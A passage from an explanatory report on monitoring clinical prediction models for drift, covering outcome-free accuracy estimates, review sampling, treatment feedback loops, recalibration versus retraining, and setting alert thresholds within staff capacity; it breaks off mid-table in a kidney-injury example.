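The scheme still requires outcomes. A hospital that has only inputs can run only the test for covariate shift. If the relation between signs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, that test will not detect the change, and the hospital will never reach the test for performance loss. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that scarce outcomes are an unsolved problem for their approach, and describe several ways to reduce the number of outcomes a hospital needs.

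### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital can estimate a well-calibrated model's accuracy from its predictions. If 100 alerts have an average predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should be true, giving an expected PPV of 30%. This estimate can adjust to a new mix of patients, but it relies on the calibration that the hospital wants to check. After concept drift, the estimate would still be 30% even if the real PPV had halved.

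Black box shift estimation uses the number of alerts to estimate a new event rate. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, as is the case in label shift. For the earlier safeguard with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formula is:

event rate = (share of patients with an alert − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

When the safeguard issued 1,175 alerts for 10,000 admissions (11.75%), the formula gave the correct event rate of 2.5%, and therefore the correct PPV of 17%.

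The method can be badly wrong if its assumption fails. Suppose the event rate is still 5% but specificity has fallen to 89%. The safeguard now issues 1,445 alerts, and the formula gives an event rate of 6.4%. The hospital would conclude that PPV had risen from 29.6% to 35%, when it had fallen to 28%.

Hospitals can also use a substitute outcome that arrives sooner or costs less to collect. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes contain errors and can drift themselves, for example when a hospital changes its billing practices. Language models may reduce the work of extracting real outcomes. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automatic monitor for a brain-bleed detector, using 332,809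 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. Reviewing that many scans manually, at five minutes each, would take nearly 28,000 hours.

### Reviewing a small sample

If clinicians can review only a few records, the choice of records matters. In the original example of 10,000 admissions, 8,650 patients had no alert, and 100 of them had the event. A random sample of 200 of these patients would contain about two missed cases on average, too few to estimate sensitivity.

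Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 missed cases are among the 1,000 patients whose scores were just below the threshold. The hospital could review 100 of those patients and 100 of the other 7,650, and would expect to find about nine missed cases. To estimate the total, it must count each reviewed patient from the first group as 10 patients and each from the second as 76.5, because it sampled the two groups at different rates. The standard error of that total is about 40 missed cases, compared with 65 for the simple random sample. An error of 40 is still large when the true total is 100, and halving it would take four times as many reviews.

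Dolin and colleagues describe a related method, active labelling, in which a program selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. These cases often reveal errors quickly, but a hospital that simply averaged the results would underestimate the model's accuracy, because the selected cases are harder than usual.

### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

Researchers at Stanford University use disagreement between models to identify uncertain cases as they arise. In Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, the example is a commercial-style "black box", a detector of brain bleeds whose inner workings the hospital can't see. The Ensemble Monitoring Model adds a confidence signal in three steps:

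1. Five further models, each with a different design and trained for the same task, examine the scan independently.
2. The program calculates the share of the five that agree with the detector. If four agree, agreement is 80%.
3. The radiologist sees whether this level of agreement calls for more, similar or less confidence in the detector's result, and can accept the result, look again or ask a colleague.

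Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 imaging studies. When the detector reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy, and this benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms regardless of how common bleeds were. When the detector reported no bleed, the warnings gave modest gains where bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the improvement where bleeds were rare.

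In a hypothetical example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity processes 10,000 scans. The monitor issues a warning for 60% of the detector's wrong results and 10% of its correct ones.

| Scans with a bleed | Detector's result | Warnings on wrong results | Warnings on correct results | Extra reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bleed | 228 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 5% | No bleed | 30 | 912 | 31 |
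| 30% | Bleed | 168 | 270 | 2.6 |
| 30% | No bleed | 180 | 672 | 4.7 |

When bleeds are rare, nearly all of the detector's negative results are correct, so even a low rate of false warnings about them produces hundreds of needless reviews. A hospital could set a stricter threshold for warnings on negative results, but it would then catch fewer missed bleeds, which are usually the detector's most dangerous errors.

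The method worked best with four or five models, and training on more than about a quarter of the available data improved accuracy only slightly. The method's own errors were mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds. It also performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups. Each new use requires a labelled set of scans for training, which smaller hospitals may not have.

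Fang and colleagues also recommend the method for detecting a decline in performance, but the results they describe concern individual scans. A hospital could track average agreement each week, but the trend would be hard to interpret. If a new scanner caused the same errors in all six models, they would still agree. If it caused errors in only the five monitoring models, agreement would fall even though the detector remained accurate.

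### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Even prompt outcomes can mislead if the safeguard has changed them. Suppose a sepsis alert correctly flags 100 patients who would all develop organ failure without treatment. Clinicians treat them and prevent organ failure in 40. The records then contain 60 true alerts and 40 apparently false ones.

A full example also includes alerts that really were false. The safeguard issues 200 alerts, of which 100 are correct, and misses another 25 cases, so its real PPV is 50% and its real sensitivity is 80% throughout.

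| Events prevented by treatment | Alerts recorded as true | Alerts recorded as false | Recorded PPV | Recorded sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 71% |
| 60 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 62% |

When staff respond better to alerts, the model appears to perform worse. If nurses responded faster and treatment prevented 60 events instead of 40, the recorded PPV would fall from 30% to 20%. The CUSUM chart in the previous section would flag this fall, and managers might restrict the alert just as it was helping more patients. If staff then stopped responding because of alert fatigue, the recorded PPV would rise to 50%, as if the model had improved.

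A safeguard's alerts can also inflate its measured performance. Some definitions of sepsis, including the one used in the four-system study of the Epic model, require a blood culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Alerts may also change a model's inputs. At BEACON's hospital, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% after comparison times. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered these tests because they had noticed the same deterioration themselves.

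#### A causal definition of accuracy

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue that a hospital must first define accuracy. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction can book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the appointment and one without, but the record contains only one. The causal positive predictive value (PPV) without follow-up is the share of patients the model flags as high-risk who would be readmitted if none of them had an appointment.

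Counting readmissions only among patients who had no appointment biases the results, because clinicians choose who gets one. If they mostly give appointments to the patients at highest risk, the remaining patients are at lower risk than average. The recorded PPV is then too low, and the negative predictive value, the share of patients rated low-risk who are not readmitted, is too high.

Inverse propensity weighting can correct this. Suppose the model flags 100 patients in two equal groups:

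| Group | Patients | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight per untreated patient | Estimated events if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 50 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Less ill | 50 | 30 | 12 | 1.67 | 20 |

Without weights, the PPV among untreated patients is 16/35, or 46%. With weights, each untreated patient also represents similar patients who received treatment, and the PPV is 60%. But the weighted estimate depends heavily on five very ill patients, and one more or one fewer event among them would change it by 10 percentage points.

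The method needs some untreated patients in every group. If clinicians treated all 50 of the very ill patients, no weight could replace the missing information. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. The method also requires the record to include every factor that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. It fails, for example, if doctors treat patients because they look unwell but nobody records those signs.

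#### Comparing methods in simulations

Feng and colleagues compared a simple CUSUM chart of recorded results with six charts that account for treatment. Three of the six used ordinary records, and three used data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. They simulated 12 settings in which the risk of readmission suddenly rose by 10% or 20%, for all patients or only some.

The simple chart detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because the chart's PPV had already dropped when the model went live, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the best one tested for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised data, and it needed no weights.

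Random assignment sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the risk changed for those without, because ordinary practice left more patients untreated and so supplied more information about them. Feng and colleagues consider the chart of over-extreme predictions reasonable for their example, though a hospital might need to recalibrate the model first, since the chart would also flag errors present from the start. These results come from simulations of one fairly simple decision, whereas sepsis treatment involves several decisions over hours, and the reasons for treatment may be harder to find in the record.

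#### Choosing a remedy

| Method | Bias that remains | Cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse only untreated patients | Clinicians leave the safest patients untreated | Low | Little |
| Adjust for treatment | The record may omit reasons for treatment | Expert analysis and detailed records | Little |
| Randomly withhold some alerts | Clinicians still treat some patients unprompted | Months of data collection | Some patients lose a useful warning |
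| Silent mode | Clinicians still treat some patients unprompted | A delay before launch, or a break in use | Patients go without a tool that might help |
| Judge by speed of treatment or patient outcomes | Other changes in care can have the same effect | Many patients and a good comparison group | Staff may discover harm only after it occurs |

Randomly withholding some alerts gives the most direct evidence because it measures accuracy without the alert's influence. Comparing patients with and without alerts also shows whether the alert helps them. But in the example where treatment prevents 40 of 100 events, suppose a hospital withholds 10% of the 200 alerts it would issue each month. Of the 20 patients whose alerts are withheld, 10 would be true cases, and about four would have an event that the alert could have prevented. After a month, the standard error of the PPV would still be 11 percentage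 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take five months and result in about 20 preventable events.

Withholding alerts would be hard to justify if they clearly work. It is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as with the Duke alert that nurses mostly ignored, or when staff can't respond to every alert anyway. A hospital could also withhold only alerts with scores close to the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about the model's accuracy for patients at higher risk.

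Silent mode suits a tool that has not yet gone live, as at Mass General Brigham (the section on safeguards built on language models describes its use in Kenya). It works less well for testing a new version while an old one is in use. The old version's alerts may lead to treatment that prevents the event, which would make the new version's alerts for the same patients look false. This problem doesn't affect the new version's alerts for patients the old version missed.

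Measuring patient outcomes also avoids the problem, because a prevented event counts as a success. But comparisons of deaths before and after launch, such as COMPOSER's in San Diego, can't show whether a disappointing result comes from the model, the staff or the treatment. The blinded review of alerts described earlier can help, because the reviewers don't see whether the event occurred.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

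Feedback from treatment does more lasting damage if a hospital uses the affected records to retrain its model. Take a model that issues alerts above a predicted risk of 30%, and two groups of patients whose risks it initially predicts correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk without an alert | 50% | 28% |
| Original model | Alert | No alert |
| Event rate in the records after treatment | 26% | 28% |
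| Retrained model's prediction | 26%, no alert | 28%, no alert |
| Event rate after retraining | 50% | 28% |

Clinicians treat 80% of the patients in group A, and treatment reduces their risk from 50% to 20%, which gives the recorded rate of 26%. The retrained model fits these records perfectly, but it ranks the two groups in the wrong order and stops issuing alerts for group A. Without the alerts, group A's event rate returns to 50%. Retraining on those new records would restore the original predictions, and the cycle could begin again.

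Retraining does the most harm when the safeguard works well. If clinicians had ignored every alert, the recorded rate would have stayed at 50% and retraining would have changed nothing. Testing on recent records would not reveal the error, because those records include the same treated patients. The problem can also spread to other models. A new model that predicts death in hospital, trained where a sepsis alert is in use, may underestimate the risk for patients with signs of sepsis, and could then mislead clinicians at a hospital without the alert.

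One protection is to predict each patient's risk both with and without treatment, as Feng and colleagues' readmission model does. Another is to retrain on patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random, although there may be too few such patients. Before retraining a model because its PPV has fallen, a hospital should at least check whether patients now receive treatment sooner or more often after an alert.

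## Recalibrating or retraining the model

Once a hospital has confirmed that a model has drifted, and that treatment prompted by its alerts doesn't explain the change, it has to decide how much to alter. The options range from repairing a data feed to building a new model. Larger changes can correct more kinds of drift, but they need more data and can make predictions worse without enough of it.

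### The sequence of updates

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, found three commonly recommended updates: recalibration, re-estimating the effects of individual predictors, and adding new predictors. Repairing the data comes before any of these updates.

| Update | What analysts re-estimate | What it can correct | Effect on the ranking of patients |
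|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Nothing | Wrong, renamed or missing inputs | Restores the original ranking |
| Shift the intercept | One number | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone, as after a change in event rate | None |
| Adjust intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also predictions that are too extreme or too close to the middle | None, if the slope is positive |
| Refit the coefficients | The intercept and a number for each predictor | Signs whose relation to the outcome has changed | Can change it |
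| Add predictors or rebuild | Some or all of the model | New treatments, tests or kinds of patients that the model doesn't represent | Can change it |

The second and third updates use the same equation as the calibration intercept and slope:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

An intercept shift leaves b at 1. As long as b is positive, a patient with a higher old risk also has a higher new risk, so the AUROC can't change. Recalibration therefore can't fix a model that has started to rank patients badly. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that these simple updates are difficult when the effects of predictors differ between the old and new patients.

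A data fault needs to be repaired even when recalibration would improve the model's average predictions. When Mayo Clinic's model stopped receiving troponin results, an intercept shift might have corrected the average prediction, but the model would still have missed signs of heart damage in individual patients.

A change in patient mix may not require shifting the model's intercept, even if it changes the event rate. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Of the original patients, 24% died, compared with 34% of the new ones. The calibration intercept was almost zero because the patients' recorded signs already accounted for the extra deaths.

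### How an intercept shift changes the number of alerts

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, but only 6% of them have the event. The correction in log-odds is:

ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −0.554

Adding −0.554 to a patient's log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.574. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.144, or a risk of about 12.6%. If the alert threshold is 15%, this patient triggered an alert before the update but no longer does. The same is true of every patient whose old predicted risk was between 15% and 23.5%.

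In a hypothetical example, 600 patients are in that range and have a real risk of 12%. Another 500 have higher predictions and a real risk of 25%.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15% | 15% |
| Alerts | 1,100 | 500 |
| True alerts | 197 | 125 |
| PPV | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| NNE | 5.6 | 4.0 |

After the update, the hospital gets 600 fewer alerts and misses 72 more cases, although nobody changed the threshold. If clinicians chose 15% because a lower risk doesn't justify a review, the update has restored what they intended. If they chose it to catch a certain share of cases, they need to lower it to 9.2%, which would bring back exactly the same 1,100 alerts. For a tool that flags a fixed share of patients, such as the VA's CAN algorithm, an intercept shift doesn't change who is flagged.

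A slope correction can have the opposite effect. If a model's predictions are too extreme and the correction uses an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 17.7%. A patient with that prediction was below the 15% threshold before the correction and now triggers an alert.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Refitting a model always improves its fit to the patients used for the update, partly because the new coefficients also fit random variation in those patients' data. This overfitting makes predictions for later patients worse. Vergouwe and colleagues designed a closed testing procedure that chooses a larger update only when the evidence supports it. The procedure uses likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well two versions of the model fit the recent outcomes while allowing for the number of values each version re-estimates.

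1. The analyst tests the refitted model against the original. If the refitted model is not significantly better, the hospital keeps the original.
2. Otherwise, the analyst tests the refitted model against the original with a shifted intercept. If refitting is not significantly better, the hospital adopts the intercept shift.
3. Otherwise, the analyst tests the refitted model against the original with an adjusted intercept and slope. The hospital adopts the refitted model only if it is significantly better here too.

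One example from Vergouwe and colleagues is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm). Doctors had developed it on 409 clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions were far too low. The first test clearly favoured updating the model, but the second found no significant advantage of refitting over an intercept shift (p = 0.40). After correction for overfitting, the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86, or 0.76 when the analysts used only the first 100 men. The AUROC was 0.75 with or without refitting, so refitting would have made calibration worse without improving how well the model ranked patients.

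The procedure can also select a large update for a small gain. With data from all 2,019 children in a study of serious infection in children with fever, it selected refitting the model, although the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. In smaller samples of the same children, it selected the original model 65% of the time and refitting 30% of the time. The selection can therefore depend on which patients are in the sample.

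Likelihood ratio tests suit regression models better than machine learning models such as random forests. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy et al., 2019) presents a test for choosing whether and how to update either kind of model. In simulations, the test generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, and no update or a modest recalibration when only the patient mix had changed.

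### Recent data or enough data

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an event becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to data from all five years will be calibrated to the middle of the period, and so will already be out of date when it is deployed.

But using only recent records makes the correction less certain. If the group with an observed risk of 6% contains 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept shift runs from about −0.82 to −0.29. The corrected risk of the patient who started at 20% could then be between 10.0% and 15.7%, a range that includes the 15% threshold. With 4,000 patients, the range narrows to 11.2–14.1%, but a hospital might need a year or more to collect that many records.

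#### Lung transplants in the United States

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) measured this trade-off for a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The US system for allocating donor lungs uses such a model, which was updated only twice between 2005 and 2015. The researchers built their version on 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009, a period when 17.8% of patients died within a year of transplant. They then applied five updating strategies to 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when the one-year death rate was 13.2%.

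The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter, using either the latest quarter's patients alone or those from the latest two years. A quarter had about 456 patients, of whom about 60 died.

| Strategy | AUROC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | AUROC, two years | Slope, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
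| Adjust intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Always refit | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

With one quarter's data, refitting severely damaged the model's calibration. It required estimating 15 parameters from 60 deaths, and in seven of the 24 quarters one of the signs used in the model was absent in every patient. With two years' data, refitting performed as well as recalibration but never better. The closed testing procedure did not reliably prevent the damage, because it selected refitting in five of the 24 quarters. However, it made only half as many updates as the fixed strategies, which Schnellinger and colleagues consider an advantage where a regulator must approve each change.

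These results favour recalibration partly because of the setting. The death rate had fallen, which is the kind of drift an intercept shift corrects, and the original model ranked patients so poorly that its ranking could not get much worse. The study also used each quarter's deaths to update predictions for the next quarter, but one-year outcomes are not known until a year later, so in practice every strategy would have had to use older data.

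#### COVID-19 in New York

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* accounted for such a delay. The models predicted whether COVID-19 inpatients at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, would survive for 28 days. The program monitored the 2,000-patient window described earlier and prepared an update if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. It applied the update to new patients only after the 28-day follow-up had ended.

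Survival rose from 77% in the first weeks of the pandemic to 89% over the following two years, so models fitted to the first wave soon became too pessimistic. The results for the group's own survival calculator, one of three models in the study, were as follows:

| Update | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| Shift the intercept | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
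| Adjust intercept and slope | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| Refit the coefficients | 1.4 points | 0.749 |

The intercept shift alone removed most of the error. The AUROC moved slightly because the program used different corrections in different months, which kept the order of patients within each period but not between periods. Without updates, the calculator had a negative net benefit across a wide range of thresholds, so acting on it would have done more harm than good. With updates, the net benefit was mostly positive.

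The team chose the 2,000-patient window and the 3-point trigger partly by testing different values on records up to November 2021. They also evaluated the models on those records, so the same settings might do somewhat worse in a new outbreak.

#### Combining old and new data

Bayesian updating lets a hospital use old data while giving it less weight than new data. It starts from the model's old coefficients and adjusts them according to the strength of the new evidence. A "forgetting factor" controls how quickly the old evidence loses weight. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated the arrival of a new treatment when few recent records were available. In these simulations, Bayesian updating ranked patients better than either refitting the model or leaving it unchanged. Refitting also made the estimated effects of predictors change abruptly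 from one period to the next.

### What updating does to gaps between groups

Recalibration usually applies one correction to everyone, and the largest group has the most influence on it. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 900 men and 100 women. The real risk is now 6% for the men and still 10% for the women, so 64 of the 1,000 patients have the event. An intercept shift lowers everyone's predicted risk to 6.4%. The error for men falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4, while the error for women rises from zero to 3.6. A separate correction for women would avoid this, but it would be very imprecise because only ten women have the event.

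Davis and colleagues studied three models on VA operations from 2013 to 2023, in which men outnumbered women ten to one. Without updates, the gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three models. Recalibrating for the whole population affected each one differently.

| Model | Accuracy gap between women and men after updating |
|---|---|
| Readmission | Returned to near its original size |
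| Death | Widened, but less than without updates |
| Pneumonia | Widened about as much as without updates |

Calibration gaps followed a different pattern, as the earlier pneumonia results show. For readmission, updating left the gaps between Black and White patients about the same size.

A model can also be more accurate for one group while missing a larger share of that group's cases. At the start, all three models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women, mainly because they correctly classified a larger share of the women who had no complication. But sensitivity was lower for women than for men by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. A hospital that wants to avoid missed cases should therefore compare sensitivity between groups before and after an update. The study was exploratory and tested many trends without a formal correction for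 multiple testing, and its results don't show which gaps will widen elsewhere.

### When to update

| Timing | Case for it | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule, such as every year | Staff can plan the work, and someone reviews the model regularly | Drift continues between updates, and some updates are unnecessary |
| When monitoring triggers it | A model that still works stays the same | Late outcomes delay the trigger, and false flags cause needless changes |
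| Continuously, as outcomes arrive | The model responds fastest | Nobody can test each version properly, and predictions can change from day to day |

Jenkins and colleagues contrast QRISK, a British score for heart attack and stroke risk that its developers update every year, with EuroSCORE, whose second version came 13 years after the first. Updating on a schedule prevents such long gaps, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes fixed schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental.

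The evidence for triggered updates comes mainly from Vanderbilt's own researchers. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) reports that a strategy based on a selection test mostly recommended occasional recalibration. Its predictions were better calibrated than those of models that were left unchanged or refitted every year. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study by the group, on kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and the resulting model was better calibrated than one retrained every year.

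*Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) tested both approaches on a model of five-year survival with cystic fibrosis, using UK records. Overall, both gave better calibration and discrimination than leaving the model unchanged. Tanner and colleagues warn that a trigger based on performance may respond slowly to a new treatment, because few patients receive it at first. A hospital can add triggers based on outside events, such as a new drug or a change of laboratory equipment.

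Continuous updating is the hardest approach to make safe. Jenkins and colleagues note that if a model changes after every patient, only the next patient is available to test each version. They suggest testing the updating system as a whole by comparing each prediction with the patient's outcome before the model learns from that outcome. Continuous updating could also change a patient's estimated risk from one day to the next while their condition is stable, which could trigger a ward alert that uses a fixed threshold.

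*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* concludes that regression models need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models.

### Testing, recording and reversing an update

Analysts need to test an updated model on patients seen after those used to update it. If they recalibrate a model on patients from January to June, they can compare the old and new versions on patients from July to September. Testing on the January–June patients would make the new version look better than it is.

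The hospital should decide beforehand what counts as an improvement. Tanner and colleagues accept an update only if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. If the margin is 0.01, they would reject a version that improved calibration but lowered discrimination by 0.02. A hospital could add the number of alerts and sensitivity to these measures, since a better-calibrated model can still miss more cases.

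The next step is to run the new version in silent mode while the old one continues to issue alerts. Staff can then count the patients flagged by both versions, by the old one only, and by the new one only. In the intercept-shift example, staff would review the 600 patients flagged only by the old version, because these patients would lose their alerts. Their outcomes need careful interpretation, since the old version's alerts may have led to treatment that prevented some events.

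For every prediction, the hospital should record the model version, the recalibration values, the threshold, the inputs and the time. Without these records, an analyst who sees PPV rise from 18% to 25% can't tell whether the patients changed or the hospital updated the model. Monitoring charts also need a new baseline after each update. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* recommends that automatic systems notify clinicians of updates and that a clinician, a developer or both periodically review them.

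Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one causes harm or an unmanageable number of alerts. The hospital needs to keep the old version working and agree in advance on what would justify using it again. It must also restore the old version's threshold. If the hospital had lowered the threshold to 9.2% for the recalibrated model and didn't reset it after rollback, the old model would trigger alerts for patients whose real risk was as low as 5.5%. Rollback can also fail if a laboratory has changed its codes in the meantime, because the old version may no longer recognise the results.

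### When the vendor's model is locked

Many hospitals can't see or change the coefficients of a commercial model, but they can still recalibrate its output. Schnellinger and colleagues point out that recalibration needs only predictions and observed outcomes, so a hospital that can export both can fit its own intercept and slope and apply them to each new score. This can also turn an arbitrary score, such as the Epic Sepsis Model's, into a usable risk estimate.

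If clinicians see only an alert and never the score, the hospital can move the alert threshold instead of recalibrating the model. Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so a different threshold on the original scores can produce any set of alerts that recalibration could. Recalibration is worth the extra work when clinicians read the score itself or when several decisions depend on different levels of risk.

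Neither method can improve a locked model's ranking of patients. To improve the ranking, the hospital can check that its data feeds supply the inputs correctly, ask the vendor to retrain the model on local patients, or replace the model. A local correction works only for the model version the hospital fitted it to. If an update lowers all of the model's predictions and the hospital keeps its own downward shift, the two corrections add up and high-risk patients may no longer trigger alerts. The hospital therefore needs notice of every update and time to retest its correction before the new version goes live.

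## Setting thresholds and delivering alerts within clinicians' capacity

Recalibration can make predicted risks accurate again, but a hospital still has to decide how high a risk must be to justify an alert. It can weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless evaluation, or start from the number of alerts its staff have time to assess. The two approaches often give different thresholds.

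### Weighing a missed case against a needless evaluation

Suppose clinicians consider one caught case worth 19 needless evaluations. If 20 patients each have a 5% risk, alerts for all of them would catch one case on average and cause 19 needless evaluations, so the benefit and the cost would be equal. Alerts are therefore worthwhile above a risk of 5% and not below it. If one caught case is worth W needless evaluations, the general rule is:

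threshold risk = 1 / (1 + W)

A W of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a W of 49 gives a threshold of 2%. To estimate W, a hospital can ask clinicians how many patients they would be willing to examine to find one who is about to deteriorate.

The rule works only if the predicted risks are accurate. When the event rate halved in the earlier example, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an actual risk of 2.5%. A hospital that kept its 5% threshold without recalibrating would be acting as if finding one case justified 39 needless evaluations, although nobody had chosen that ratio.

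Net benefit uses the same trade-off to compare thresholds, or whole models. If t is the threshold risk and n the number of patients:

net benefit = (true alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, t / (1 − t), equals 1/W, so each false alert cancels a small part of a true one.

For the 10,000 admissions with an event rate of 2.5%, the hospital considers a higher threshold that would lower sensitivity from 80% to 70% and raise specificity from 90% to 95%.

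| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 1,175 | about 663 |
| True alerts | 200 | 175 |
| False alerts | 975 | about 488 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 75 |
| PPV | 17.0% | 26.4% |
| NNE | 5.9 | 3.8 |

The change avoids about 488 needless evaluations but misses 25 more cases, or one for every 19.5 evaluations avoided. The change is worthwhile unless catching one case is worth more than avoiding 19.5 needless evaluations. The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients for different values of W. A net benefit of 121 means the alerts do as much good as catching 121 cases with no false alerts.

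| Needless evaluations that one case is worth | Current threshold | Higher threshold | Evaluating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −44 | 53 | −2,188 |
| 9 | 92 | 121 | −833 |
| 19.5 | 150 | 150 | −250 |
| 49 | 180 | 165 | 51 |

In the top row, the current threshold does more harm than having no alerts, which would have a net benefit of zero.

The average NNE can hide this trade-off, so a hospital should judge a change of threshold by the alerts it adds or removes. Clinicians who would accept ten evaluations per case might be satisfied with the current threshold, because its NNE is only 5.9. But the higher threshold would remove about 512 alerts that contain only 25 cases, an NNE of 20.5.

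Saving staff time rarely justifies missing cases on its own. At ten minutes each, those 512 evaluations take about 85 hours, or 3.4 hours per case found, which most hospitals would accept to catch sepsis early. However, not every patient found benefits from the alert. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 22% of the sepsis patients whom the Epic model identified had not already received timely antibiotics. At that rate, staff would spend about 16 hours for each patient whom the alert could help. False alerts also interrupt other work, lead to unnecessary antibiotics and can contribute to alert fatigue, so W has to include these harms as well as staff time.

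### Starting from the number of alerts staff can assess

Net benefit gives every needless evaluation the same weight, but an alert is much more disruptive when the only available nurse is with another patient.

Suppose the 10,000 admissions are one year's patients, and a team can assess two alerts a day, or 730 a year. The current threshold produces 1,175 alerts. If the team assesses 730 of them without regard to risk, it finds about 124 cases. The higher threshold produces 663 alerts, so the team can assess them all and finds 175 cases, even though sensitivity is lower at that threshold.

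That calculation assumes the team can postpone alerts on busy days. The higher threshold produces 1.8 alerts a day on average, but if they arrive at random, more than two will arrive on about 27% of days. A sepsis alert can't wait until the next day, so the hospital needs spare capacity or a rule for whom to see first, such as the patient with the highest score.

Capacity alone is a poor basis for a threshold because it is unrelated to patients' risk. If sicker patients fill the wards, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital that limits itself to two alerts a day will stop issuing alerts for patients who would have triggered one a month earlier. If the predicted event becomes rarer, the hospital will still issue two alerts a day, but for patients at lower and lower risk. The VA's CAN algorithm had this problem because it always flagged a fixed share of patients.

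A hospital can calculate both thresholds and compare them. If staff can handle more alerts than the relative harms justify, the hospital has no reason to use the spare capacity. If they can handle fewer, the difference estimates the harm caused by the staff shortage. A hospital that considers a case worth 49 needless evaluations but can assess only 663 alerts misses 25 cases a year because of the shortage. Managers can weigh those missed cases against the cost of another nurse.

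Neither calculation transfers well to another hospital. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools reached the same conclusion, that hospitals must tailor their operating points. (The section on safeguards built on language models covers tools whose thresholds developers set by the wording of a prompt.)

### A threshold sweep for acute kidney injury

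The same numerical threshold can create very different amounts of work for clinicians, depending on the model. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, built five types of model on records from one Korean hospital and tested them there, at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV, a US research database of intensive care records. The three sites supplied 157,323 admissions.

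The team simulated continuous monitoring on these past records, so no clinician saw an alert and the study can't show how staff would have responded. Each model made a prediction every 12 hours over the 72 hours before onset for patients who developed kidney injury, and at comparable times for the others. The researchers varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the results at 0.5 for four of the models, with AUROCs from the standard test at the first hospital.

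| Model | AUROC in standard test | NNE at a threshold of 0.5, range across sites |
|---|---|---|
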